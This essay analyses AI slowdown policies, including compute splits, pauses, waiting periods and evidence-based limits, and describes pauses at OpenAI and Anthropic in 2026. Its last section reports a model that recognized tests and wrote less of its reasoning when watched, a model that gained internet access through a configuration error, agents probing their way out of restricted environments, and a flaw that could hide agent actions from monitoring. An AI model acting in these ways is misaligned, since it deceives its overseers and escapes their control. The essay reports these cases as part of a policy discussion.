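"Slowing down AI" can refer to many different policies, and whether a policy would help depends on where the danger comes from. The table shows how five policies would change the total risk under three sets of assumptions from the earlier sections. In the first, danger comes only with gains in capability, and safety research responds to compute exactly as capability research does, so only the split of compute between them matters. The second adds state risk, which grows with every month that dangerous systems stay in use. The third leaves out state risk but adds safety work that takes calendar time, such as human review and lawmaking.

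| Policy | Only the split matters | State risk | Safety work that needs calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute for every use | No change: capability and safety knowledge speed up together | Lower: each dangerous level lasts for less time | Higher: fewer months of slow safety work before each new level |
| Pause, all compute serves customers | No change: both kinds of research stop and later resume where they left off | Higher: current systems stay in use longer and safety research stands still | Lower: review and lawmaking go on while capability stands still |
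| Pause, freed compute goes to safety | Lower: knowledge grows before the next gain in capability | Lower if the new knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, otherwise higher | Lower: all safety work gets ahead of capability |
| Larger safety share, taken from customers | Lower: more knowledge at each level | Lower: the same exposure with better protection | Lower: more knowledge at each level, though the slow work gains nothing |
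| Newest models may not do AI research | Lower if safety research is exempt, otherwise no change, because both kinds slow down | Higher without an exemption, because exposure lasts longer; with one, it depends on how much safety research gains | Lower: capability research slows and the slow safety work doesn't |

Moving compute from serving customers to safety work is the only policy that lowers the risk under every assumption. Even this could work less well than hoped, because competing laboratories may respond to better safety by speeding up. The models give three different predictions for the effect of increasing compute for every use, so nobody can show that a general speed-up is safe or dangerous without first specifying where the danger comes from.

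The prediction for a pause in which all compute serves customers changes if safety research keeps even a little of that compute. Researchers then add to safety knowledge while capability stays constant, so the risk decreases under the first assumption too.

### The pacing letter and the AI Futures Project's options

The July letter from employees of AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked for the tools needed for a slowdown, not for an immediate slowdown. Its 1,171 signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said the world might need to "buy time" to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Buying time helps most if some of this work can't speed up when AI progress does, which is the assumption in the last column of the table.

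In August, the AI Futures Project suggested four ways for the US government to use such tools. The simplest is a temporary pause during which all compute serves customers. The Project sees this as a stopgap while officials and auditors prepare something better, so the benefit also comes mainly from calendar time. In Gan's scenario, where half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, a month of such a pause at the start of takeoff would reduce the later cumulative hazard by about 0.058 and add only 0.002 through exposure. The Project warns that companies could still generate training data for later use and that their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

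Under the Project's second option, companies would have to devote, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The publication requirement is meant to solve the problem of distinguishing safety research from capability research. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would pay for the compute and then give the results to its competitors.

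But a company may not want its researchers to use its best code in experiments they have to publish, and they may learn less about the systems that matter from experiments on other code. The Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, allow some exceptions, and raise the minimum once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress.

These two minimums change both the pace and the split, and Gan's formulas can separate the effects. The calculation below starts from his usual split and assumes, as the Project does, that the safety research would advance capability as much as devoting another 5 percent of compute to capability research.

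| Change | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% |
| Safety gets 25 percent, taken from customers | 18 months | 46% |
| Capability research slows, safety stays at 5 percent | 28 months | 51% |
| Both, as the Project suggests | 28 months | 19% |

The numbers depend on Gan's learning curve and on his calibration to the Project's own guesses, so they aren't independent evidence for the proposal. But the option's benefit doesn't depend on pace mattering in its own right. In the earlier illustration with step risk only, the same change in the ratio of safety to capability compute would lower the risk from 72 to 33 percent. Neither model includes the number of running copies of a system. If more copies mean more danger, raising customers' share from 45 to 70 percent would undo some of the benefit.

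The third option limits which models may do or assist AI research. The Project's best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule has little effect while progress is slow and a large effect once it is fast. At month 9 of Gan's full-speed path, research with a nine-month-old model would be about two thirds as productive as research with the newest one, and by month 18 only 15 percent as productive. The gap would be smaller under the rule, because slower progress would make models nine months apart more similar.

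The Project also likes the rule because the public would probably get each model before the laboratory could use it for research, which would give society more time to respond. The rule would also delay any chance for a misaligned model to sabotage research or pass its own aims to its successor. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research could accept the rule too, since it would do little harm if they were right. The rule's effect on the split depends on whether safety research is exempt. The Project would like to exempt it, but not if that made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Without an exemption, the argument for the rule depends on safety work that doesn't need the newest models.

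The last option is the cap on monthly risk that Gan tried to represent with a year's pause. It can be adopted without deciding whether pace or the split matters, but it depends on outside assessors being able to measure the danger. A company could move quickly whenever it had strong evidence of safety. In August, the Project thought this was probably the ideal system if the government could run it well. It also warned that companies would press assessors for low estimates and that a monthly cap might not reward long-term alignment research.

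By December, the Project no longer favoured this approach for the near term. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. Lifland cites a recent post in which the group argues that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) are not currently the right basis for pacing.

Limits on compute could fail if researchers published a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A commenter raised this objection when the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The Project recommends this scenario but doesn't predict it. The commenter wanted to restrict the sharing of AI research, which Plan A would make public. Daniel Kokotajlo of the Project replied that secrecy would make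 it harder for the public to judge the risks.

### Limits that depend on evidence

In 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed limiting AI research only under certain conditions. The proposal would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, making models safer or protecting society from their misuse.

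IFP's proposal works mainly by changing how compute is split. IFP thinks capabilities might still improve much faster under such a policy than they do today, so speed alone is not its target. But IFP also fears that protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered viruses won't be ready in time, and building that protection takes calendar time. Moving compute to customers would not directly reduce state risk and might increase it.

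People who disagree about how fast AI will improve itself can still agree on a conditional proposal, since a sceptic can accept a threshold that they expect nobody to reach. For now, IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures, such as better monitoring of automated research and technology for verifying agreements. It wants measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger is small, and that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage. It worries that without such preparation, a frightened public might demand cruder policies, such as a general ban on new data centres.

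How well thresholds work depends on the quality of the evidence about whether companies have crossed them, and IFP reports conflicting evidence. Anthropic's tests suggested that its recent models were improving faster than the earlier trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

### How much delay would be enough?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps towards slowing AI progress: giving outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. He would use the extra time for alignment, interpretability, more thorough testing and better day-to-day operations, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express).

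Amodei therefore relies on safety work that needs time, and he thinks that time is more valuable now than it was in 2023. He considered calls for a pause pointless then because models couldn't act coherently or deceive people in significant ways. Studying their alignment, he writes, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

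*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) adds a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve later ones. This is similar to the AI Futures Project's nine-month limit but much shorter. Lifland's modelling suggests that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

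Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement during the pause. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe good operations and moderate caution are enough, because Anthropic's strategy can't be justified otherwise.

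Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a small risk. In Gan's scenario, a two-year pause at the start of takeoff would lower the risk from 75 percent at full speed to about 18 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would take a pause of almost four years, even if every month of safety research remained as productive as the first. So someone could accept Gan's model and agree both with Amodei that two years would help greatly and with Lifland that two years would be far too little.

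According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI could become. Such limits restrict the final level of capability, regardless of the pace of progress or the split of compute. They could lower the risk even if danger came only with gains in capability, because nobody would take the most dangerous steps while the limits held.

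### The case for going faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for faster progress relies on state risk, and it holds only if safety policy speeds up too. Most proposals to speed up AI would speed up the technology alone, so defending them also requires arguing that the reduction in state risk outweighs the lost time for safety work.

Another argument for speed is that people would get the benefits of AI earlier. Amodei, who wants slower progress, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would bring cures sooner, a delay would mean that some people die of diseases AI could have cured, even if the delay has no effect on the risk of catastrophe. This argument doesn't show that fast development is safe. As Bostrom's calculation showed, people can accept the argument and still prefer some delay if the delay would make AI enough safer.

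The third argument is that if US laboratories slowed down and Chinese ones did not, less careful developers might build the most dangerous systems first. Amodei says the US lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project estimates a lead of about 4 to 8 months in capability, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese companies rely heavily on learning from new American models and methods.

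ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. It concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy.

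Longer release delays reduce the danger from public use but don't slow capability research, because laboratories can keep building stronger systems internally. They therefore reduce state risk from widely used models but do little about step risk, unless the laboratories use the time to make their next models safer.

### When is a month of delay worth most?

The AI Futures Project thinks time is much more valuable late in takeoff than early on, because rushing is more dangerous later and researchers have more capable AI systems by then to help with alignment and governance. This is one of its objections to holding capability research at a constant share of compute. The problem appears in Gan's formulas, where the 70 and 25 percent minimums lengthen takeoff by about ten months, but more than nine of those months fall in the first half of the rise in capability.

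Gan reaches the opposite conclusion because in his scenario knowledge gained early protects every later system, and a late delay keeps a very dangerous system running.

These two views rest on different assumptions. In Gan's baseline, a month of safety research is equally valuable throughout takeoff, while the Project expects better AI systems to make late research more productive. The next table, also calculated from Gan's formulas, shows how productive a late month would have to be, compared with the first month, for the delay to lower total risk by the same amount. The last column assumes that the laboratory can continue its safety research with its dangerous systems switched off during the delay.

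| Timing of the delay | Dangerous systems stay in use | Laboratory switches them off |
|---|---|---|
| Month 15 | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Month 16 | 2.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Month 17 | 6.0 times | 2.3 times |

Fairly modest improvements in safety research are enough to make late delay the better choice if laboratories can withdraw dangerous models, but the improvements have to be much larger if customers, governments or the laboratories themselves depend on those models too much to switch them off. Cases where researchers need to run a dangerous model to study it would fall somewhere between these two. The Project's proposed cap on monthly risk would help by giving companies a reason to withdraw dangerous models.

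Delay might also be most valuable when AI systems are moderately capable. Weak systems need few precautions, and very capable ones might do most of the safety work on their successors. In between, systems could be dangerous before they were reliable enough to help, so making them safe would take the most resources relative to making them more capable. Slowing only this stage would lose fewer benefits than a long general slowdown, but a regulator would have to recognise the stage when it arrived.

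That difficulty is one practical reason to start early. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing is warranted from roughly the milestone it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin now. But they note that governments that wait may change their minds, or may recognise the milestone only after companies have passed more dangerous ones.

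Starting early would also give regulators practice and set a precedent. But it would lengthen the period before automated coding more than the takeoff afterwards. If most of the danger falls late in takeoff, as in Gan's scenario, much of the extra time would come when systems were still fairly safe. That time would be useful only if what researchers learned from those systems applied to later ones. Starting early might also use up part of the lead over China, although laboratories could use the time to improve their security and keep rivals from stealing later models.

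### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. Outside testers found that, about half the time, Astra recognized that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

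OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. So OpenAI used some of its compute for security testing while this training was paused. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked.

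Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, disclosed further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's delay was different because it was preventive. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic capabilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights,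 the numbers that make up a trained model. He says that no incident prompted the decision.

Dozens of Anthropic engineers moved from capability work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were moving, according to UA.News. The company also began training sensitive models on isolated computers and dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The delay stopped one large training run, but smaller-scale capability research continued. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

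Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because a company can release its next model six weeks late while its researchers still make nearly all the discoveries they otherwise would have.

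Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to do capability research, exempting alignment, security and safety work. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise throughout takeoff would delay Anthropic's full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. By his estimates, a short delay for every such model slows progress more than a longer interruption of one training run.

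Outsiders can't check how long Anthropic's delay is. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic decides when the work is finished. The company had already told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month, and it released two new models on 9 November. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

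None of these pauses can show how much a slowdown reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause halves the chance of catastrophe in a given month from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of a safe month rises only from 99 percent to 99.5 percent, so a safe month is almost as likely without the pause. Even a hundred safe months in a row would be weak evidence that the pause helped, because the chance of that is 61 percent at the lower risk and 37 percent at the higher one, and nobody could repeat the test after a catastrophe.

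The companies also changed several things at once. OpenAI blocked internet access and repaired its safeguards while training was paused, and Anthropic moved staff to safety work while it delayed its training run. Even if their next models prove safer, the slower pace may not be the reason. We also don't know what would have happened without the pauses, or whether rivals used the time to catch up.

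Most of the possible benefit also lies in the future. Better alignment methods might protect systems that don't exist yet, and stronger security might guard against a theft that nobody would have attempted anyway. The companies can count the flaws they fixed and the engineers they moved, but nobody knows how much these changes lowered the hazard.
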